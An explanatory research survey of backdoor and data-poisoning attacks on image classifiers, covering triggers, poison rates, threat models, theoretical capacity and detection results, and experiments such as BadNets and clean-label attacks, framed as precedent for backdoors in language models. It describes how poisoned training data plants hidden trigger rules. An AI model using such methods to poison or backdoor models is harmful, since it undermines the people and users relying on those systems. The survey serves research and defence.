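# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on image classifiers as the precedent for attacks on language models

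## What a training-time backdoor is

A training-time backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns during training. The rule changes the model's output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data or altering existing ones.

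Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017, on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), work on text followed, first on models that label text and more recently on large language models that generate it. Most published attacks still concern images, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST. It therefore matters in practice which findings about image classifiers also hold for language models, especially autoregressive code models, which write programs by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

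### How a classifier learns

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. In supervised learning, every training image has a label naming its class, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit the labels.

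A loss function makes "fit" precise. The most common choice for images, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, explain, is cross-entropy. For an image $x$ with label $y$ it comes down to

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the labelled class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the whole training set. Nothing in the formula separates a right label from a wrong one: the algorithm works to lower the loss on a stop sign labelled "speed limit" just as it does on every honest image. Data poisoning exploits exactly this.

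An epoch is one complete pass through the training set. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs, so training uses each picture many times. Developers also often split training into two stages. Pretraining teaches a model general features from a large dataset, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a specific job. Fine-tuning takes little computation, sometimes a few hours on one graphics processor, so many people start from a model that somebody else has trained.

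### Poisoned examples, counted

A backdoor attack is one kind of data poisoning. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish untargeted attacks, which make a model worse overall; targeted attacks, which make it fail on a few specific inputs; and backdoor attacks, which make it fail wherever the trigger appears. Untargeted poisoning tends to be easy to notice because accuracy drops, whereas a backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

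CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, has a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes of 5,000. It and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, dominate the field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on one or the other. An attacker might pick 500 CIFAR-10 training images from nine of the classes, paste a small patch into each, and change their labels to the tenth, the target class. The poison count is then 500, and the poison rate, the share of all training examples that are poisoned, is 500 / 50,000, or 1%.

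A poisoning percentage means little unless one knows what it is a percentage of. The 500 patched images are 1% of the whole dataset but 9.1% of the target class, which now holds 5,500 images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls the second figure the class poisoning ratio. Dunnett and colleagues instead divide poisoned examples by clean ones, which hardly matters at 1% (500 / 49,500 is 1.01%) but gives a ratio of 100% when half the dataset is poisoned. For language models, the natural unit may be the token. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) insert 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all, and report this as 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens.

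The 500 images above are an example of dirty-label poisoning. The attacker gives them wrong labels, so a person checking the dataset could notice a frog labeled "truck". In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct to a human, which is how *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines its attacks. This restriction is realistic when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, such as a security company that collects files from the public and labels them with its own scanners. Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label attacks.

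A trigger can be static, meaning it is the same in every poisoned example, or dynamic, meaning it changes with the input. Some backdoors respond to the trigger in any image, while others respond only in images of one chosen class.

### Why a clean test set reveals nothing

Before deploying a model, a careful buyer measures its accuracy on images held out of training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first papers in the field, includes this check in its definition of the attack. The buyer rejects any model below a target accuracy, so the attacker must deliver one that passes.

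Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, none of which contains the trigger. A normally trained model classifies 9,500 correctly, and the backdoored one 9,490. Their clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, is 95.0% and 94.9%, a gap that two normal training runs could easily produce. The backdoor does not show up because the test never measures how the model responds to the trigger. A larger clean test set would not help unless it happened to include images with the trigger.

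To see the backdoor one has to measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* defines it as a fraction, which comes down to

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{hit}}}{N_{\text{other}}}$$

where $N_{\text{other}}$ is the number of test images from outside the target class, and $N_{\text{hit}}$ is how many of those the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. The denominator excludes images that belong to the target class anyway. In the example this leaves 9,000 images. Add the patch to each, and if the model assigns 8,820 of them to the target class, the attack success rate is 98%. Without the exclusion, an honest model that ignored the patch altogether would still score around 10%, simply for recognising trucks as trucks.

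Computing the attack success rate requires the trigger, so a company that has just downloaded a model cannot measure it. Researchers can report the rate because they carry out the attack themselves.

A high attack success rate also does not measure how precisely the model has learned the trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) therefore adds a test with a wrong trigger, which should never activate an ideal backdoor.

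### What the attacker controls

Experiments on backdoors grant the attacker very different powers. Three threat models cover most of them:

- The attacker supplies some data. The victim gathers training examples from the web or from a third party, a few of them malicious, and then trains the model honestly.
- The attacker runs the training. The victim hands the job to an outside service, which can change the data, alter the training procedure or write the parameters directly. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) notes one limit: the service has to return a model with the structure that the customer ordered, or the customer would notice.
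- The attacker publishes a pretrained model. The victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data, so the backdoor has to survive training that the attacker does not control. That survival is persistence.

The pretrained-model scenario reflects common practice. In a survey of practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use none. Yet just 12 of the 32 backdoor papers that the survey compared with practice studied this setting.

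If changing a few training examples is enough to plant a backdoor, then someone who runs the whole training process can plant it too, but an attack that requires control of training may not work for someone who can only change examples. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to interfere with training in any way, but mainly used poisoned data, so their result is also some evidence about the weaker attacker. Four of the nine image attacks that Dunnett and colleagues tabulate rely on control of the training procedure, so they provide little evidence about what someone could do by slipping files into a public dataset.

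The defender's options also depend on who trains the model. A victim who trains on a third party's data can inspect and filter that data, but one who outsources the training can only examine and repair the returned model.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, another well-known way to fool a classifier. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a change to an input, often an imperceptible one, that causes an honestly trained model to misclassify it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a pattern in advance, and training makes the model misclassify inputs that contain it. This requires access to both the training process and the input at the time of use.

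Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", and argue that fixing them would not affect backdoors. A backdoor relies on what neural networks are meant to do, which is to recognise some property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently.

Models trained on untouched data often learn shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. The report gives the example of a model that associates cows with grass. Finding a trigger-like pattern in a model therefore does not prove that anyone put it there.

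### From one label to a sequence of tokens

An autoregressive language model has no labels in the classifier's sense. Its training data are sequences of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and its loss on one sequence is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term in this sum is the cross-entropy loss from before. The "image" is the text so far, the "label" is the next token, and the classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. There are typically tens of thousands of them, compared with ten classes in CIFAR-10. So a language model is in a sense a classifier applied $T$ times, which is probably the best general reason to expect findings about image classifiers to apply to language models.

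There are also reasons to doubt that results from image classifiers carry over to language models. A backdoor in a classifier has to change one answer, but a backdoor in a language model may have to produce a long string of tokens, and the probabilities multiply. If each of 100 tokens has a 0.99 probability of matching what the attacker wants, given that the earlier ones matched, the whole string appears only 37% of the time. At 0.999 per token, it appears 90% of the time. This matters a lot when the attacker needs an exact output. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) studies such attacks and plants keys of up to 100 characters. Other attacks need much less, since one bad line can make a program insecure. The training signal also differs. A poisoned image contributes a single loss term, for the attacker's label, while a poisoned document contributes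 one term per token, and many of those may have nothing to do with the trigger.

Images and text also differ as inputs. Pixel values can shift by tiny amounts, so an attacker can use calculus to optimise a trigger or make it too faint to see. Text is discrete, so a token can't be adjusted slightly, and a clumsy substitution changes the meaning or, in code, breaks the program. For defenders, the number of possible texts is a bigger problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that it helps make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models.

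Many image defences also rely on there being few classes. With ten classes, a defender can check each one for a small pattern that forces every image into it. A generative model has no fixed target classes to check. For this reason, *BadJudge* (2025), which studies backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers, rules out such methods in the generative setting.

Language models are trained differently from image classifiers. A language model typically goes through pretraining on enormous amounts of web text, then one or more rounds of fine-tuning. An attacker can insert poison at any stage, but clean data seen later may remove its effect. Developers also often pass over the data only about once. In 100 epochs of image training, 500 poisoned examples expose the model to the trigger 50,000 times, compared with 500 times in a single epoch. It isn't obvious in advance how much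 this difference matters.

Even the metrics need new definitions for language models. One of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues test makes a model switch from English to German. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that switch, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that do not. Unlike a classifier's clean accuracy, this metric doesn't measure how well the model does its task, so a model could score 100% and still have become worse at writing. Another backdoor makes the model produce gibberish. Its outputs don't divide naturally into successes and failures, so they measure how much less predictable the text becomes after the trigger.

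Much of the research on code models cannot settle which of these differences matter, because the models it studies do not write code. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 backdoor attacks on code models. Only five deal purely with writing code, such as completing a program or turning a question into a database query. Two more mix code-writing with classification, and the other nine search, summarise, name or analyse code, or flag malware. One of the mixed cases, *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023), covers five tasks, two of which resemble image classification because the model only has to decide whether a piece of code is vulnerable or whether two programs do the same thing. Outside code research, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) still defines a backdoor by a single target label.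 A successful attack on a vulnerability detector shows that the image result carries over to discrete inputs, but leaves open whether it carries over to long outputs.

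## Theory: why a classifier can hold a hidden rule

Clean training data usually does not fully constrain a model, so the model can fit that data and still contain a backdoor. Most proofs based on this idea concern models far simpler than the ones people deploy. A few lines of arithmetic can show the effect in the simplest case, a linear classifier.

### A weight that clean data never touches

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products, and picks a class by the sign of the total. Suppose each picture has three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the third pixel is black (0) in every clean picture. With the weights (4, −4, 0), a picture scores positive, meaning "dog", if its first pixel is brighter than its second, and negative, meaning "cat", if the first is darker. Now suppose the third weight changes from 0 to 5.

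| Picture | Score with weights (4, −4, 0) | Score with weights (4, −4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat (0.2, 0.9, 0) | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Same cat, third pixel lit (0.2, 0.9, 1) | −2.8 | +2.2 |

The third pixel is 0 in every clean picture, so its weight of 5 adds nothing to the score, and clean accuracy stays exactly the same. Lighting that pixel adds 5 to the score. No clean picture can score below −4, so the trigger raises every score to at least 1, and the classifier labels every cat a dog.

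Ordinary training is enough to put a weight on the third pixel. For cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to that weight is $(p - y)\,x_3$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "dog", $y$ is 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 otherwise, and $x_3$ is the third pixel. Clean pictures have $x_3 = 0$, so they contribute nothing, whatever their labels. The lit cat with the false label "dog" starts at $p \approx 0.06$ and contributes about −0.94, so training raises the weight. Only regularisation, a penalty on large weights, lowers it. Clean data can even help the attacker, because it stops training from fitting the false labels with the weights on the first two pixels.

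The unused direction can be any weighted combination of pixels. Photographs rarely have a pixel that never changes, but they vary much less along some combinations than along others. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along it eventually succeeds as the dataset grows. It also proves that if each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that varies in every direction, the squared length of the trigger has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, and the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least.

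These two results apply beyond linear models, but they assume that the learner converges as fast on poisoned data as on clean data. Wang and colleagues' examples are classical methods such as nearest neighbours. The assumption is plausible but unproved for a deep network trained by gradient descent.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, quantified leftover freedom. They consider two-class problems in which training picks a classifier with the fewest training-set errors from a fixed family. They assume that some member of the family, $h^*$, labels everything correctly, that the trigger does not change an example's true class, and that the poisoning is dirty-label.

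Their memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the family contains a classifier that gives the label $b_i$ to everything in $X_i$ and still agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability 1. This is how many arbitrary extra rules the family can hold while still labelling clean data correctly. It can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

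To measure capacity for backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that an attacker can reach by adding an allowed trigger to examples from outside the target class. A successful backdoor exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1. A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

In the three-pixel example, clean pictures occupy two of three dimensions, which leaves a capacity of at least 1. More generally, if clean data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ input dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - s$. The capacity drops to zero when clean data fill a convex region and no inputs lie outside it, because any tilt of the decision boundary changes some clean predictions.

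More flexible families don't need an empty region. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct answer changes $s$ times over that interval, and the classifier may change its answer up to $d$ times. The capacity is then at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because the classifier can flip its answer at a single point and flip back immediately. Each such point uses two changes and affects a random clean input with probability zero.

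The condition "with probability 1" is strict enough to exclude a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy by a tenth of a percent, a loss an attacker would readily accept. A capacity of zero would therefore be a weak safety guarantee.

The definition and both theorems apply to neural networks with two output classes, provided that training actually minimises errors. However, Manoj and Blum calculate this capacity only for simple families of classifiers, not for a deep network on real images. Deep networks can fit images with random labels, which suggests that their capacity is large, but fitting random labels is less demanding than fitting extra rules while leaving every clean prediction unchanged.

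### How much poison the proofs require

For a linear classifier with an unused direction, Manoj and Blum show that the attack works with a number of poisoned examples on the order of

$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. With enough clean data, the poison rate can be as close to zero as one likes, as long as the poison count is high enough. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where the number of poisoned documents decided success and their share of the training data did not.

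The match is only qualitative. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so $V$ is about 3,073 for a linear classifier. If we set $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.05 and ignore the unknown constant, the formula gives roughly 61,000 poisoned examples, more than the entire training set. The theorem guarantees that this many are enough, but real attacks succeed with far fewer.

Wang and colleagues, whose own results assume a fixed poison rate, left open when a backdoor can succeed as that rate shrinks to nothing. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, gave an answer at the extreme: a single poisoned example can be enough. Earlier proofs for a single example required an attacker who knew the exact training data or its exact distribution. Here the attacker needs to know only

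- a bound on how large clean inputs can be,
- the number of training examples,
- the type of model, the learning algorithm and the strength of regularisation, and
- the range of the model's outputs.

The proof relies on the fact that in high-dimensional space, a randomly chosen direction is almost perpendicular to any given example. Each clean example therefore does little to counteract a poisoned example placed along such a direction. The poisoned example can outweigh the clean examples' combined effect if it is long enough, because an example's pull on the weights of a linear model grows with its length. The length the proof requires increases with the number of clean examples, so the attacker replaces many ordinary-looking poisoned examples with one that may be enormous.

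The theorem holds for linear classifiers trained with regularised hinge loss (the loss behind support vector machines) and for linear regression with regularised squared error. For regression, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model to tune the trigger. With high probability, the backdoor then works on every clean input.

There are two results on clean accuracy. If the poisoned example lies in a direction that clean data never use, the best poisoned model and the best clean model make identical predictions on all clean inputs, as in the three-pixel example. Otherwise, Peinemann and colleagues show that the expected error on clean data is at most $1/(1 - 1/n)$ times the expected error on the poisoned mixture, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, this factor is 1.00002. The bound assures the attacker of low clean error only if the model does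 well on the mixture, which the theorem does not establish. The bound also treats the training set as a random draw from the mixture, which would contain the poisoned example only about 63% of the time.

In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example made the trigger work on every test input in the classification tasks, with at most a modest loss of performance on clean data. On CIFAR-10, reduced to vehicles against animals, the poisoned example was no longer than the largest clean image, but the trigger was about four times that length, so a triggered input would probably not be a valid picture. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a defender would notice any of this.

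The proof also extends to neural networks, under heavy restrictions. The layers must be very wide, the weights must stay close to their random starting values during training, and the network must have no bias terms (constants added at each layer). Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so a sufficiently large trigger can outweigh everything else in the picture. Most practical networks do have biases. No one-poison theorem covers next-token prediction, and applying the argument to language models faces a more basic obstacle because tokens are discrete and an attacker can't scale one up a thousandfold.

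### Triggers that look like ordinary features

A lit pixel is easy to recognise if the defender knows that it is black in every clean picture. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that defenders in general have no such knowledge. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to predict "cat". But a picture of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labelled, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag it. Their second example is a shortcut that nobody planted, like the association of cows with grass. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can change the prediction to "tennis ball", which is one of ImageNet's classes.

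They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature, and "find the backdoor" is not a well-defined task. They argue this from examples and do not prove it as a theorem. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal counterpart. It considers a detector that has access to the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but must work against every attack whose poisoned examples differ sufficiently from clean ones. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, no such detector can do better than chance in the worst case. If it is finite, an error rate of 10% on images the size of CIFAR-10's requires at least $10^{3697}$ training examples.

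This proof doesn't depend on the model or on the data being images, so it also applies to deep networks and text. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same formula gives more than $10^{233}$ training examples. But the proof only rules out universal detectors. A method that targets a particular kind of attack may work well, and the obstacle disappears if clean and poisoned examples never overlap, as with an unused direction. A defender who knows precisely what clean data look like could therefore, in principle, detect the backdoor that doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

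Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the average output of the model on held-out examples with a given feature when exactly $k$ training examples contain that feature. The output here measures how firmly the model favours the labelled class. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

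or how much one more example helps. The assumption is that, at a chosen value of $k$, the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples. They justify it by the attack's own success: a working backdoor takes $g$ from low to high, so the curve must be steep somewhere. And if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

In return, they can guarantee that the solution of a certain optimisation problem is exactly the set of poisoned examples, provided that the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and that a linear formula accurately predicts how the model's output depends on which examples were in the training set. Solving that problem exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate the solution. Estimating the linear formulas took 100,000 trained models per setting. In eight CIFAR-10 settings, removing the most suspicious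 examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85%, from as little as 11%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in one setting, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poison rate. The models were trained on random halves of the data, which still contained about 1,250 poisoned examples. Adding one more poisoned example can have a large effect at some counts, but it made no difference at this one. Training on 30% of the data instead fixed the problem. The definition of strength would also work for a language model's next-token loss, but training 100,000 language models of a useful size is not realistic.

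Manoj and Blum prove that detection is possible under a different assumption, that the defender knows which triggers the attacker might use, such as all sufficiently small changes to an image. The defender can then use adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of every example. This trains the classifier to label a cat "cat" under every allowed trigger, but the poisoned data contain triggered cats labelled "dog". With enough poison, no classifier can fit both, so training either stops at a high loss, which signals poisoning, or produces a classifier that resists the backdoor. They also show that, when poison makes up at most a modest share of the data, filtering out enough of it and learning a resistant classifier are nearly equivalent problems. A small experiment on MNIST was consistent with the theory, but they leave open how well adversarial training detects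 backdoors in deep learning.

### What is known about next-token prediction

Wang and colleagues prove an extension of the unused-direction result to conditional generative models, which learn a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Language models that predict the next token fit that description. But the proof requires a direction in which clean inputs never vary, and it isn't obvious what that would be for text. One could look for it in the model's internal representation, but that changes during training. Their only experiment with a generative model used a diffusion model that draws handwritten digits.

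The nearest result on memorisation capacity is in *Next-token prediction capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024), which bounds the number of distinct contexts for which a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, can fit arbitrary next-token distributions. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, with the lower bound proved for one-layer transformers. These bounds describe total capacity, but backdoors depend on how much capacity remains once the model has learned to predict clean text correctly, which the bounds do not give. Manoj and Blum's definition also involves a single label, so it would have to be extended to cover long outputs.

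One theorem does cover language models directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if a trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, an attacker cannot make it too complex for any defender to work out, the way a digital signature is too hard for anyone to forge. A backdoored model can be used to classify inputs as triggered or not, by checking whether the backdoor fires. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure.

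Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the backdoored models separated triggered from untriggered inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both the models and the reconstructions performed at chance. The models still scored 82% to 87% on the second rule's training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

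This does not contradict the impossibility results, because a defender facing an unknown attack lacks the labelled examples of triggered inputs. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or optimise the poisoned inputs against the rule. It concerns only whether the backdoor fires, not how reliably a model could then produce a long malicious output.

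## Experiments on image classifiers trained from scratch

The experiments came before the proofs. In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested something close to the three-pixel example on a real neural network. They brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits, after checking that this corner is dark in every clean image.

### Digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues used a small standard network for MNIST that misclassified 0.5% of clean digits after normal training. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, they trained a model to classify the first digit as the second whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoored models' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the normal network's, and in some cases slightly lower. On triggered images, the models gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

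In a harder version of the attack, the model had to label every triggered digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4, which it could only do by still recognising the original digit. The error on triggered images averaged 0.56%, hardly more than the normal network's 0.50% on clean ones. A backdoor can therefore give each class its own wrong label, as well as assign one fixed label to every triggered image.

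The attack would have been harder for someone who could only contribute images. In some cases, training did not converge on the poisoned data until Gu and colleagues changed settings such as the step size and the number of images per step, which their threat model allows. They also used a lot of poisoned data, noting that the attack still worked at a poison rate of only 10%, which is very high by later standards.

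Their second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a detector that finds the signs in a picture and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a sticky note, in one of three designs, and the attack was meant to make the detector label stop signs bearing the sticker as speed limits.

| Model | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
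|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Sticker 1 | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Sticker 2 | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Sticker 3 | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With two of the three stickers, average accuracy stayed within a point of normal, but every backdoored model got worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, one by 12 points. A buyer who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three models, but checking each class separately might have led them to reject the second.

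A sticker also covers part of the sign, so any model would misclassify some triggered signs. In a variant of the experiment where the attacker wants any wrong label for any triggered sign, the sticker reduced the normal network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of the signs with stickers correctly. Gu and colleagues also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only a single photograph.

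BadNets found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the sign detector that became active only when the sticker was present. It used these neurons in testing whether the backdoor survives retraining on Swedish signs.

### An attacker who only supplies data

Later the same year, Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker controls training, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training data, and can only add a few examples before the victim trains as usual. They trained a face-recognition network on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and counted an attack as successful only if the model was more than 85% confident in the wrong identity.

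Five poisoned examples were enough when the trigger was one particular photograph. In all ten repetitions, the model identified that photograph, and slightly noisy copies of it, as the person the attacker had chosen. This is close to a targeted attack, since no other face triggers the misidentification.

A trigger that anybody can wear requires more poisoned examples. When the trigger was a specific pair of glasses, 57 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% after normal training. Other glasses never activated the backdoor.

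Those 57 images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would be about a tenth of an average target's pictures, since the average person in the dataset has fewer than 500. Training also drew the same number of pictures of each person in every epoch, so the poisoned share of the target class probably mattered more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was fainter in the poisoned images, 57 examples still gave over 90% success for a pair of sunglasses, but only 7% for a pair with thinner frames, which needed roughly ten times as many. The paper attributes this to the sunglasses covering more of the face. Results varied more when people wore real glasses. Two of five volunteers in sunglasses fooled the model in every photograph after 40 poisoned examples, while the other three did not, even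 after 200.

### Poison with correct labels

All of these attacks rely on wrong labels, which are easy to notice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry hid 100 mislabelled images containing the trigger among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole dataset by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. A person checking those 300 worst fits would have noticed that something was wrong.

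The alternative of putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class mostly fails. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. If a model can already recognize a bird from the rest of the image, training does little to make it associate the trigger with the bird class.

Clean-label poison therefore has to be hard to classify without the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry altered the poisoned images so that a classifier would struggle with them but a person would still agree with the label. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, with no apparent loss of clean accuracy. The original BadNets attack was "very successful" with the same number of mislabelled images, so the attack is less effective when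 the labels are correct. Adding more poison helps only up to a point. When every training image of the target class carried the trigger, the model relied on it entirely and could no longer recognise the class without it.

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure. When the attacker knew these only approximately, the attack was weaker but still worked better than the naive version.

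Developers usually train image classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, called data augmentation, to improve accuracy. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, augmentation made a small trigger in one corner essentially useless, but it made the attack more successful when flips and crops could not remove the trigger. The success of attacks in nearly every other experiment of this kind may therefore depend on whether the classifier was trained with augmentation, even though developers don't use it for security.

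### Many attacks on the same dataset

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with six attacks at various poison rates to create test cases for a new defence. At a rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, four of the six attacks had success rates near 100%.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Li and colleagues switched off data augmentation for the attacks because augmentation weakens backdoors. When they moved from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, they left out some attacks they could not reproduce from the original papers. The finding that 250 images are enough is therefore solid for CIFAR-10 without augmentation, but less solid for other datasets or for training with augmentation.

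Their results also show that poisoning can lower a classifier's accuracy on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 89.1% accuracy when trained on clean data. With a poison rate of 10%, its accuracy on clean images averaged 83.6% across ten attacks. A developer could notice a loss of more than five points. On traffic signs, the average loss was only about one point.

### One protocol, and what it hid

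Researchers tended to test each new attack in their own way, which made comparisons unreliable. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences under one protocol, using five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, four datasets and four architectures. It reports 11,492 attack–defence pairs. The toolkit leaves out methods that are hard to reproduce or whose results vary widely between runs.

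Even these attacks were sensitive to details. Most researchers choose at random which images to poison, and Wu and colleagues note that the success rate often varies a lot between repeats of the same experiment. The method of choosing images made a clear difference at a poison rate of 1% but hardly mattered at 10%. Small changes in the strength of the trigger could also decide whether an attack worked. Without a defence, success mostly rose with the poison rate, but several defences that fine-tune the model on clean data removed backdoors more easily at 10% than at 5%.

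Architecture mattered for some attacks but not others. Wu and colleagues tested five attacks on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. An attack that faintly overlays one image on another did about equally well on all three networks. BadNets worked well on all of them and best on VGG. The other three attacks, whose triggers vary with the image, generally did worse on VGG, the only one of the three networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer). Wu and colleagues suspect that these shortcuts amplify the backdoor's signal, but they call the observation preliminary, and three networks are too few to isolate the effect of one design feature.

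Dunnett and colleagues used the same toolkit for an independent evaluation of 288 attack scenarios, focusing on methods that remove a backdoor from a trained model. They dropped the LIRA attack after it performed poorly in their first tests. Only two of the 16 defences clearly improved on a simple baseline from 2018, and both lost more clean accuracy.

A shared toolkit makes results comparable, but its mistakes spread to the studies that use it. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found one in the configuration files of BackdoorBench. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, normally falls during training. For three attacks, the files schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, when training ends. The original implementations train for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench had shortened the run without changing the schedule.

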